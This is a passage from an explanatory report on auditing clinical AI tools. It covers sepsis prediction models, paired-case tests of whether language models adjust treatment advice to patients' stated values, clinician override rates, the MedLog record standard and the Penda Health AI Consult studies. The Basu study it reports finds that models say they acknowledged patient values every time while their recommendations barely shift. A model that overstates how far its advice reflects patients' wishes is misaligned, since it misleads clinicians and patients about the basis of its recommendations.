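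The point about tuning is fair, since local adjustment might have improved the scores. The argument about the threshold is weaker. Raising it would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would have missed more. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUC. The 183 patients come from the researchers' own results. They had sepsis, triggered an alert and did not receive timely antibiotics. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, about 38 for each of these patients. A rapid response team might accept that workload, but a ward nurse probably would not. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and when it begins.

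In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own patients. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, which requires organ function to worsen around the time of a suspected infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version running in the background on the same patients.

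They also repeated the treatment check, counting only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the median warning before clinicians acted ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. The new version's predictions therefore seem to depend on much more than clinicians' orders. However, its alerts were live during the study and could have influenced those orders, a problem discussed in a later section.

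Dutta and colleagues avoided this by running the second version in silent mode for 198,494 encounters across the Mass General Brigham hospitals around Boston. Cutting off scores at the first culture or antibiotic order made little or no difference to the AUC, but cutting them off at the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75 under Sepsis-3. The fall is hard to interpret because a related measure based on PPV rose in the same analysis, which suggests that the cut-off also changed the mix of patients. Even so, the fall means that hospitals should keep running this check, especially as the inputs still include procedures and medicines given.

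In the same study, the model's measured performance varied with the definition of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition behind Medicare's hospital quality measure, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. At thresholds chosen to balance missed cases and false alarms, the PPV was 11%, 7% and 6% respectively. A quality manager who wants to improve the hospital's Medicare results and a doctor who wants to treat infections early could reasonably disagree about how good the same scores are.

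Most of the remaining complaints about the second version concern its accuracy. At the four health systems, thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases gave a PPV of only 13% to 26%. Those thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could end up with a very different trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. A 2025 evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi in an emergency department found an AUC of 0.90 for the second version and 0.77 for the first.

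Results also depend on whether researchers count patients or predictions. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at three hospitals near Boston without local training. They found an AUC of 0.86 and about 6 false alerts for every true one when they used each patient's highest score. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a score, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse would experience. Wong's and Dutta's teams found higher AUCs for individual predictions, between 0.75 and 0.86 over periods of 4 to 12 hours, but they used different methods and their hospitals had trained the model locally.

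Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, and that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using the second for live predictions.

### Organising the search for failures

An auditor who sets out to test the label may overlook other faults, such as a broken data feed or a group of patients missing from the training data. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) describe a broader procedure in *The medical algorithmic audit*. The auditor first defines the clinical task and its intended users, then maps the parts of the system that could go wrong, from the training data to how staff respond. After collecting documents and data, the auditor tests for the failures that seem most important and decides with the users and the developer what to change.

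The procedure ranks possible failures using failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. The team considers how much harm each failure could do, how often it is likely to happen and how easily someone would notice it. A wrong prediction target should rank high because it affects every prediction and nobody would notice it from ordinary accuracy reports. A database outage may do more harm on the day it happens, but staff will see that the scores have stopped.

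Liu and colleagues recommend three kinds of test. In exploratory error analysis, someone reads individual mistakes and looks for what they have in common. At Michigan, a reviewer who read the records of patients with late alerts might have noticed that clinicians had usually started antibiotics before the alert. Subgroup testing compares results across types of patient, as in the cost audit. In adversarial testing, the auditor invents or selects difficult cases to see where the model fails, for example a septic patient for whom nobody has ordered tests.

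Subgroup tests can still miss a wrong target if they use the training label. If the cost algorithm's developer had compared how accurately it predicted cost for Black and White patients, the results would have looked fair. A wrong target also doesn't always produce a gap between racial groups. When Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the second sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, they found no major differences beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. For the first version, comparing scores from before and after treatment revealed the problem.

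### What an auditor needs to see

Neither audit required the model's code. An auditor needs every patient's scores, the time of each score, and health records that show what happened to the patient. The data must include patients the tool did not flag, because without them the auditor cannot calculate sensitivity or find people the tool missed. The auditor also needs to know the threshold in use and which patients got the extra care. To compare groups, the auditor needs records of characteristics such as race, even if the model does not use them.

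Hospitals often already hold much of the information an audit needs. The Michigan researchers only had to retrieve scores that the model had produced during ordinary care. It is harder to find out what the model was trained to predict. Epic said in 2021 that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and Dutta and colleagues note that full details of the second version's development are available to customers. That helps a hospital's own staff but not a patient group or an academic elsewhere.

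An outside auditor who has a model's scores and patient records, but doesn't know what the model was trained to predict, can compare the scores with several outcomes that the developer might have used, such as next year's costs, hospital admissions and the number of chronic conditions. If patients from different groups who have equal scores also have equal costs but are not equally ill, the developer probably trained the model on cost or something close to it. The auditor can also plot how scores change around an event. A score that is flat for hours and jumps after a doctor orders antibiotics is probably responding to the order, or to something that happened at the same time.

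These methods can show that a score serves the users' aim badly, but auditors can only infer the cause until the developer confirms it. To test a remedy, an outsider can rank patients by an independent measure of need and see who would have been selected, as in the swapping simulation. Training a replacement model on a new label also requires access to the original model's inputs.

Even an auditor with full access cannot see outcomes that nobody recorded. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed, and who received neither, is counted as not having had sepsis. The evaluation would record a false alarm if the model flagged that patient and a correct result if it did not. An early warning would matter most for these patients, but the evaluations of the second version that rely on Sepsis-3 leave them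 out of the sepsis cases.

An audit can find missed sepsis cases by having clinicians read the records of untreated patients without seeing the model's scores. This is slow. If 1 in 500 untreated patients had sepsis that everyone missed, a random sample of 1,000 records would contain about two. Reviewers would find more cases by starting with untreated patients who died or went to intensive care unexpectedly, but they could not use that sample to estimate how common missed sepsis is across the hospital.

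## How can a language model's advice be tested against patients' values?

The cost and sepsis audits compared scores with patients' health records. A language model's treatment advice is harder to check this way because two patients with the same illness may reasonably want different treatments. Suppose a man with advanced cancer can expect to live 14 months with chemotherapy or 9 months with comfort-focused care. Trials and guidelines can support a model's recommendation of chemotherapy, but whether it is right for him depends on how he values months spent on treatment.

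Yu and colleagues describe a way to measure this, the time trade-off, in which people say how much time in good health they would accept in place of a longer time in a worse state. If the man thinks ten months on chemotherapy are worth six in good health, 14 months on it are worth 8.4. Comfort-focused care, with its 9 months, is then better for him, assuming he would count those months as good. For a patient who thinks ten months on chemotherapy are worth eight good ones, the 14 months are worth 11.2, and chemotherapy is better. A model that gives both patients the same advice will therefore be wrong for one of them, even if the advice is defensible.

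### Paired cases

Paired-case testing checks whether a model's advice changes with the patient's values. The tester writes a short clinical case, or vignette, and makes copies that keep the same diagnosis, test results and treatment options and change only what the patient wants. In one copy the patient states no preference, in another the patient cares most about comfort, and in a third the patient wants to live as long as possible.

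The tester runs each copy repeatedly to measure how much the model's advice varies by chance. Rewording a preference without changing its meaning shows how much the advice depends on phrasing. Clinicians or patients who have not seen the model's answers then say what they would recommend for each copy. The tester compares the two shifts:

gap in response = (shift in the model's advice) − (shift in people's advice).

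A good test includes cases where the patient's preferences should not change the advice. For example, a patient with crushing chest pain who prefers natural remedies still needs an electrocardiogram.

### Separating a response from noise

Suppose a hospital tests a model on the cancer case. It runs each version 20 times and shows the two main versions to separate groups of 20 clinicians.

| Version of the case | Model recommends chemotherapy | Clinicians recommend chemotherapy |
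|---|---|---|
| No preference stated | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| No preference, run again | 13 of 20 | |
| Comfort matters most | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Same wish, reworded | 7 of 20 | |

Running the case again or rewording the wish changed the count by one. Stating the wish changed it by eight, from 70% to 30%. The standard error of that 40-point shift is

√[(0.7 × 0.3)/20 + (0.3 × 0.7)/20] ≈ 0.145,

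which gives a 95% range of about 12 to 68 points. The range excludes zero, so the model did respond to the preference. But it includes the clinicians' shift of 60 points, so the hospital can't yet tell whether the model responded too little. If 100 runs of each version gave the same percentages, the range would narrow to 27 to 53 points and suggest that it did, although the clinicians' figure is also an estimate from a small group.

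A single run of each version would reveal very little, because a model whose advice did not depend on the preference, and which recommended chemotherapy 70% of the time in both versions, would still give different advice in 42% of such comparisons (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). More runs reduce the noise for one case, but testing whether the model also responds to preferences about other conditions, such as heart failure, requires more cases.

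### The Value Sensitivity Gap

According to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, a group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School has proposed labels that would show the priorities built into clinical AI tools. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) set out to measure what such a label might show.

Basu tested four models on two vignettes based on the notes of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each vignette had 13 versions. One stated no preference, and the other twelve each added a statement from the patient. These statements gave two opposing views on each of six subjects: involvement in decisions, quality versus length of life, risk, treatment burden, cost, and natural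 versus conventional treatment. For example, a cautious patient says, "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." Each model answered each version once, for 104 trials.

The models also rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu calls the average rating without a stated preference the default value orientation. The value sensitivity index (VSI) is the size of the shift that a preference produces, as a share of the largest possible shift:

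VSI = |rating with the preference − rating without it| / 4.

The directional concordance rate (DCR) covers the eight preferences that Basu expected to move the rating up or down:

DCR = (number that moved the rating in the expected direction) / 8.

Finally, the value acknowledgment rate is the share of trials with a stated preference in which the model reported acknowledging the patient's values.

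| Model | Default rating | Mean VSI | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 8 of 8 |

The acknowledgment rate was 100% for every model, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu warns that a doctor could find the text reassuring when the recommendation has barely changed. The paper describes these shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but its own formula gives about 13% to 27%.

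The 100% figure is weak evidence because Basu instructed the models to take preferences into account and then asked whether they had. The VSI may also make the models look less responsive than they were, because its average includes four statements, such as wanting to hear all the options, that Basu did not expect to change the rating. How far a rating could move in each direction also depended on the model's default. Gemini's default was 2, so its rating could rise by three points but fall by only one. It rose by two points when patients wanted to live as long as possible and did not fall when they put quality of life first, perhaps because its advice was already conservative.

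With only two vignettes and one run of each version, Basu could not measure how much a model's answers vary by chance. Basu set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero, but that does not guarantee identical answers. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) also set the temperature to zero and gave five models 60 yes-or-no ethics cases three times each. Depending on the model, 85% to 100% of cases got the same answer every time. DeepSeek-R1 was the least consistent. It had also shown the largest shifts in Basu's test, although Basu ran it on a local computer and may have used a different version.

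The study also lacked an independent judgment of how much the advice should have changed. The ratings came from the models themselves. For a patient with chest discomfort, the safest course may be the same whatever the patient thinks of natural remedies.

Basu then tried six changes to GPT-5.2's prompt on the heart case. Two, scoring each treatment against several criteria and stating the model's default leanings first, raised the DCR from 4 of 8 to 5 of 8. Listing the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift. None of the six produced a statistically significant change in the ratings. One added a second, critical review of the recommendation, but Basu did not feed the criticism back, so it could not have changed the advice.

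### Comparing models with doctors

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used more cases and measured the noise. Its benchmark, VALUEPRISM, contains 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the parents of a very premature baby with severe brain bleeds want intensive care to continue, while several clinicians worry that it is disproportionate. The researchers ran 12 models ten times on each case and surveyed 25 US physicians.

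In a further test of three models, the researchers counted how often a model's advice departed from its usual answer. It did so in 3% of runs when they repeated the case unchanged, in less than 9% when they reworded the passages about values, and in 23% when they reversed those passages, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. The models were therefore responding to more than wording. The physicians saw only the original cases, so it is hard to say whether 23% is too low.

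In 82% of the original cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. The physicians were much more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Patients who all use the same model will therefore mostly hear one view of a dilemma, even where a patient who saw two doctors might hear both.

To estimate the priorities behind these choices, the researchers labelled each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or neutral (0) towards four values: autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm, and justice. They then found the weights that best explained each model's choices:

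log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum over the four values of [weight × (label for option 1 − label for option 2)].

When the weights are converted to percentages, the physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7%, while GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro gave it between 6.1% and 12.8%. The exact weights depend on the labels, which are judgements. When eight physicians relabelled the cases, only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of all four values, although GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 remained among the furthest from the physicians. The physicians were also standing in for patients, whose priorities may differ.

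### Details that should not change the advice

Paired cases can also show whether a model's advice changes with details that should make no difference. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender or the tone of the text and asked five models whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Ten doctors answered the same questions, and none saw two versions of the same case. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did. Its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the text was more emotional or colloquial.

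Since a rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority view stayed the same. The doctors' average accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. Newer models may be less affected by rewrites.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions, varying the patient's identity, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested Chinese models in a similar way and ran every prompt 25 times to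 observe the random variation directly.

### What clinicians' votes measure

Another way to evaluate a model is to ask clinicians which answers they prefer. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, built a website where clinicians enter a question, see answers from two randomly chosen models and vote for one. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. The ranking gives each model a score *s*, fitted so that

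probability that model A beats model B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)).

A high score means that clinicians tend to like the model's answers. They gave reasons for 153 of the votes, and about a third of those cited depth and detail, compared with about a fifth for accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that answers with more bold text did better even after adjusting for length and other features of style, although these adjustments changed the overall ranking little. They acknowledge that clinicians may favour an answer that is persuasive but wrong.

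An accurate answer that doctors prefer can still serve the patient badly. Suppose a doctor asks about treating early prostate cancer. One answer describes the surgery in detail, and the other is shorter but suggests asking how much the patient would mind incontinence. The doctor might reasonably vote for the first, even though the second is more likely to lead to the treatment the patient wants. Some questions have little to do with the patient's aims, such as "How to maximize billing in outpatient clinic," which was one of the sample questions on MedArena. A hospital could learn more from such votes by stating a patient's preference in the question and asking patients to vote as well.

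### Vignettes and live care

The main objection to these tests is that vignettes do not show how a model behaves in live care. Patients seldom state their priorities in one clear sentence. In *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, language models played patients with preferences set in advance, and researchers who did not know those preferences rated the conversations. They recognised one patient's wish for less testing or treatment in only 42% of conversations, but another's wish for lower costs in 98%. A doctor may also leave the patient's wishes out of the prompt, or ignore the model's advice.

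Because of these differences, passing the test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use than failing it. A model that ignores a plainly stated preference is unlikely to do better when the patient only hints at it during a long conversation, but a model that responds well to the plain statement may still miss the hint.

Live data have a different weakness, because they don't show what the model would have advised the same patient if the patient had wanted something else. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2026) consider comparing the choices of patients with and without a language model's help. They point out that a difference could mean that the model steered patients, or that it helped them understand what they wanted. Hospitals can also read real conversations, which a later section covers, and turn the preferences they find into new test cases.

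### Repeating the test after a model change

A hospital needs to test the assistant as its own staff use it, with the same hidden instructions, reference documents and access to records. The role those instructions give the model can reverse its advice, as it did for GPT-4 in the growth-hormone case. A vendor's label describing the model's values could help a hospital choose a product. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* notes that such a label might show that a model agrees with most insurers but not with most patients. But the label might not apply once the hospital has added its own instructions.

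The hospital could write 30 vignettes about fictional patients facing decisions that its doctors often handle. Running four versions of each vignette 20 times would produce 2,400 answers. A second model could sort the answers by recommendation, with staff checking a sample. Chandak and colleagues had a human reviewer check 50 answers that a model had sorted, and the reviewer agreed with the model on all 50. Before the first run, clinicians and patients should agree on which preferences ought to change the advice and how large a gap in response would require action.

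The hospital should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or its own staff change the instructions. When Chandak and colleagues ran their dilemmas on GPT-5.6 Sol, its majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. The weight on autonomy rose from 6.1% to 12.0%, still far below the physicians' figure. With 30 vignettes and a 95% standard for each, one or two would appear to change by chance, so the hospital should rerun any that appear to change before raising them with the vendor. Clinicians should also read the new answers, since a patient preference that previously had no effect on the model's advice may now affect it.

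## What do accepted and overridden recommendations show?

The usual measure of how clinicians respond to a tool's advice is the override rate, the share of its recommendations that they reject. A high rate may mean that the tool gives bad advice or that clinicians are ignoring good advice.

Suppose an alert fires 1,000 times and clinicians override it 900 times. Reviewers then read the records without knowing what each clinician decided. Their judgments imply that 80% of the overrides and 70% of the acceptances were correct.

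| | Alert right | Alert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Overridden | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The alert was right 250 times. The clinicians were right 790 times, because they accepted 70 correct alerts and overrode 720 wrong ones. If only 20% of the overrides had been correct, the alert would have been right 790 times and the clinicians 250. The override rate would still be 90%, but the hospital's main problem would be clinicians overriding correct alerts.

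Although 80% of the overrides were correct, clinicians also dismissed 180 correct alerts, perhaps because the 720 wrong ones had led them to expect false alarms. Switching the alert off would not help those 180 patients.

This calculation assumes that either the alert or the override was right. When the best treatment depends on what the patient wants, as in the chemotherapy case, reviewers need another category for decisions that could reasonably go either way. The recorded response may also differ from what the doctor did. A doctor might dismiss an alert because she had already ordered the treatment, or click "accept" and then do nothing.

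### Reviewing a sample of decisions

Reviewing only the overrides would miss the 30 wrong alerts that clinicians followed. But a random sample of 100 alerts would contain only about 10 acceptances. The hospital could instead review all 100 acceptances and a random 100 of the overrides, then weight each result by the size of its group:

share of alerts that were right = (100 × 70% + 900 × 20%) / 1,000 = 25%.

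Pooling the 200 reviews without weighting would give 45%. With 100 overrides reviewed, the 95% range for the share that were correct is about 72% to 88%.

To keep the review blind, someone removes the tool's advice, the clinician's decision and everything that happened afterwards from each record. Reviewers who knew a patient had died would probably judge an override more harshly. The reviewers write down what they would have done, and a colleague compares this with the advice and the decision. Two people should review at least some cases independently, so that the hospital knows how often they disagree.

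The hospital should then break the results down by unit, staff role and patient group. In the example, 720 of the overrides might have happened during the day, with 90% correct, and 180 at night, with only 40% correct. The overall figure would still be 80%, even though most of the night-time overrides were wrong. A sample of 100 overrides would include only about 20 from the night, so the hospital would need to review more night-time overrides before acting.

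### What to record

Reviewers can judge a decision only if they can reconstruct it. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record that a system creates every time a clinical AI model runs. Harvard's Zitnik Lab, which helped develop MedLog, lists nine fields for the record in its *MedLog API Specification*.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | The model and version, with references to its documentation |
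| User | The person or software that ran it |
| Target | The patient, insurance claim or other subject of the output |
| Inputs | The data or prompt that the model received |
| Artifacts | Intermediate material, such as retrieved documents or confidence estimates |
| Outputs | The score, text or recommendation meant for the user |
| Outcomes | What clinicians did next and what happened to the patient |
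| Metadata | Times, server details and identifiers that link related records |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments |

The system starts the record when the model starts running and adds the outputs, outcomes and feedback in later messages, so a record exists even if the model fails before producing an answer. The outcomes field is the hardest to fill, because a doctor who orders fluids an hour after an alert may be responding to the alert or to the patient's condition. Noori and colleagues suggest recording how strong the evidence is for each link between an output and an outcome. Conversations with AI assistants often have no button for accepting or dismissing advice, and a later section covers how to study them.

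Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026) announced four pilots in the US, Switzerland and Vietnam, which Noori and colleagues describe in an updated version of their paper. In Bern, MedLog collected 223,840 records from 212 intensive care patients whose doctors received warnings of circulatory or respiratory failure. About 16.5% of the alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention, so the team stopped sending alarms during that hour.

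The Bern records also showed that, among patients who were about to deteriorate, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory test was under 2 hours old but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could take a falling score as good news when it only meant that nobody had tested the patient recently. Counting overrides would not have found this problem, because scores that low might not trigger an alert for the doctor to accept or override.

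After an alarm for circulatory failure, 74% of patients had a lactate test within four hours, compared with 60% after randomly chosen times without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted some of the tests, but Noori and colleagues note that doctors could have noticed the same deterioration without them.

In the Ho Chi Minh City pilot, a study doctor assessed alerts about 15 tetanus patients whom the doctor was not treating. The doctor was more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest patients, possibly because their deterioration was already obvious. For one patient, the doctor dismissed or was unsure about five alerts that came in the six hours before staff recognised the most severe stage of the disease. Another 20 alerts were more than six hours from that change, and the researchers counted them as false. Reviewers therefore need to decide in advance how early an alert can come and still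 count as correct.

The other pilots covered a language model that fills in sepsis quality reports in San Diego and a model that predicts missed appointments in New York. The New York model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of its predictions, so the error would hardly affect an overall average.

### The record system's own audit log

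Health record systems also keep an audit log of what staff do in them. The US privacy law HIPAA requires these logs, which record activity down to individual clicks, according to *Autoregressive Language Models For Estimating the Entropy of Epic EHR Audit Logs* (2023). In *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery*, Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson (2026) give the example of an emergency doctor who opens a scan result at 07:42, six minutes after a stroke alert. The log entry may contain the time, the doctor's name and role, the patient, the action, the item opened and the workstation.

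These logs don't record what an AI model advised, but analysts can match them with MedLog records by patient and time. Suppose two doctors dismiss the same sepsis alert. One opened the patient's blood results and notes first, while the other closed the alert within a second and moved on to another patient. The first probably considered the advice, and the second may have dismissed it out of habit. Analysts can't be sure from the logs, because the first doctor may have opened the results without reading them, and the second may have just seen the patient in person.

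Eberhard and colleagues argue that the meaning of each row depends on what else was happening. The 07:42 entry could be an ordinary check or a sign of poor coordination, depending on the stage of the stroke protocol and who had already seen the scan. They recommend treating any use of these logs to assess, discipline or score individual clinicians as high-risk and requiring separate justification and oversight for it.

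### Written reasons for overriding

Some systems ask clinicians to give a reason when they override an alert. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) analysed 560 such reasons from 50 primary care clinicians in Chicago. The alerts followed fixed rules about opioids, risky medicines for older patients and unnecessary tests. Clinicians who overrode an alert could type a reason that colleagues would see in the record. If they left the box blank, the system added a note that they had given no justification.

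Three doctors rated the reasons clinicians wrote and were uncertain whether 65% of them were clinically appropriate. They saw only the text, which averaged 29 characters and was often as brief as "anxiety" or "discussed". The 65% therefore mostly reflects how little clinicians wrote, rather than how many decisions were doubtful. Reviewers with the full record might have been able to judge many more of the decisions.

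The reasons were still useful for improving the alerts. Some clinicians justified a test by typing a diagnosis that would have prevented the alert if it had been on the patient's problem list. Others described a conflict with the patient's wishes, as when a patient was very reluctant to stop a medicine despite repeated discussions of its risks. Interviews can draw out fuller explanations.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

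One of the largest studies of how clinicians respond to a language model's advice took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training instead of a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record during a visit. Each time the clinician completes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the tool shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones or red for a safety-critical problem. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but doesn't have to change anything.

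*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics between January and April 2025. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers work there. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the rest, the tool ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could see which ones those clinicians would have received.

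A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after a month's introduction. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories than those without it, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment, or about 7 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits.

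Doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Their kappa scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Visits took longer when clinicians had the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

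Penda measured clinicians' responses with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last check of any section was still red. At first the rate was between 35% and 40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those who didn't, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda then arranged for respected colleagues to coach the clinicians and praised those who used the tool well. It also sent each clinician their own rate and showed which tenth of their peers they fell into. The rate dropped to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

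About 80% of visits with the tool ended without a red alert, but so did about 60% of visits in the silent-mode group, in which clinicians never saw the alerts. Comparing the two groups let the researchers tell how much of the result to credit to the tool and the campaign around it.

Korom and colleagues point out that clinicians who ended a visit with an alert still red might not have seen it, or might have seen it but not read it or disagreed with it. Early in the study, the software often responded too late. One infant died after a visit in which the tool had produced red alerts recommending oxygen. The researchers couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the system did not yet record acknowledgments. A log therefore needs to include whether an alert appeared on the clinician's screen, as well as what it contained.

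### The later randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. This time nobody offered clinicians incentives to use it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but it may have missed a smaller benefit.

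NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the trial, emphasises the quality of decisions. Expert reviewers rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool, AI Consult. However, the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and a reviewer may rate the same care more highly when the note explains it better. The trial found no clear difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly.

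An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged only 284 of these decisions justified. The other 716 included at most 232 refusals, so in at least 484 of them the clinician had followed some or all of the advice. A log with only "accepted" and "overridden" as options might have counted all of these as acceptances.

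The panel had to read the tool's advice to rate it, which may have made its members more likely to agree with it. Asking members what they would have done, before they read the advice, would have reduced this risk.

An acceptance rate also weights every accepted alert equally. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credited AI Consult with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. An acceptance rate would count that visit the same as one in which the clinician filled in a missing temperature.

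### When a measure becomes a target

Before Penda ranked its clinicians, they had no particular reason to care about their left-in-red rate. The ranking gave them a reason to clear red alerts whether or not they agreed with them. A clinician could correct the treatment, add details to the note, or reword the note until the alert cleared. Any of these would lower the rate, even if the patient's care stayed the same.

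Some clinicians had good reason to leave an alert in red. One complained that the tool flagged injections even after they had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. If a clinician switches such a patient to tablets to improve their own ranking, agreement with the tool goes up but the patient is worse off. The rating panel found no significant treatment error in 32% of visits where the treatment section was left in red, so the target for alerts left in red probably shouldn't be zero, although the clinicians with the lowest rates had reached zero by the end of the study.

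The evidence suggests that the campaign improved care as well as compliance. The panel's doctors, who knew nothing about the rankings, found a 4% reduction in treatment errors in the first month and a 13% reduction in the main period. But the ranges around these figures overlap, and Penda was also making the software faster and adjusting its thresholds during the first month, so the study can't show how much the rankings contributed.

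When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest that the larger effect may be due to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Clinicians with AI Consult had been writing notes for one language model to check, and another language model might rate those notes more favourably than a doctor would.

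A hospital can track the compliance rate alongside regular blind reviews that are not used to rank anyone. If the rate keeps improving while reviewers find as many errors as before, clinicians are probably learning to satisfy the tool. The hospital should also let clinicians close an alert by recording that they disagree, and leave those cases out of any target until someone has reviewed them.

Ranking clinicians also requires a fair comparison, because a clinician who sees more complicated patients will probably get more red alerts. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem with self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. California made companies report each time a test car's automated system disengaged, but the companies tested different vehicles on different routes, so a lower count did not prove that a car was safer. Lin and colleagues recommend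 that anyone comparing such data first state what the data measure, how many opportunities there were for the event, where it took place and how it was recorded.

The setting also limits what hospitals can conclude from Penda. At Penda, one clinical officer usually handles the whole visit, so it is fairly clear who responded to an alert. On a hospital ward, a nurse might acknowledge an alert, a junior doctor might read it and a consultant might make the decision an hour later, so the hospital would have to decide whose response to count.

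### High acceptance and automation bias

A high acceptance rate can be as misleading as a high override rate. If clinicians accept 95% of a tool's recommendations, the advice may be excellent, or the clinicians may have stopped reading it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

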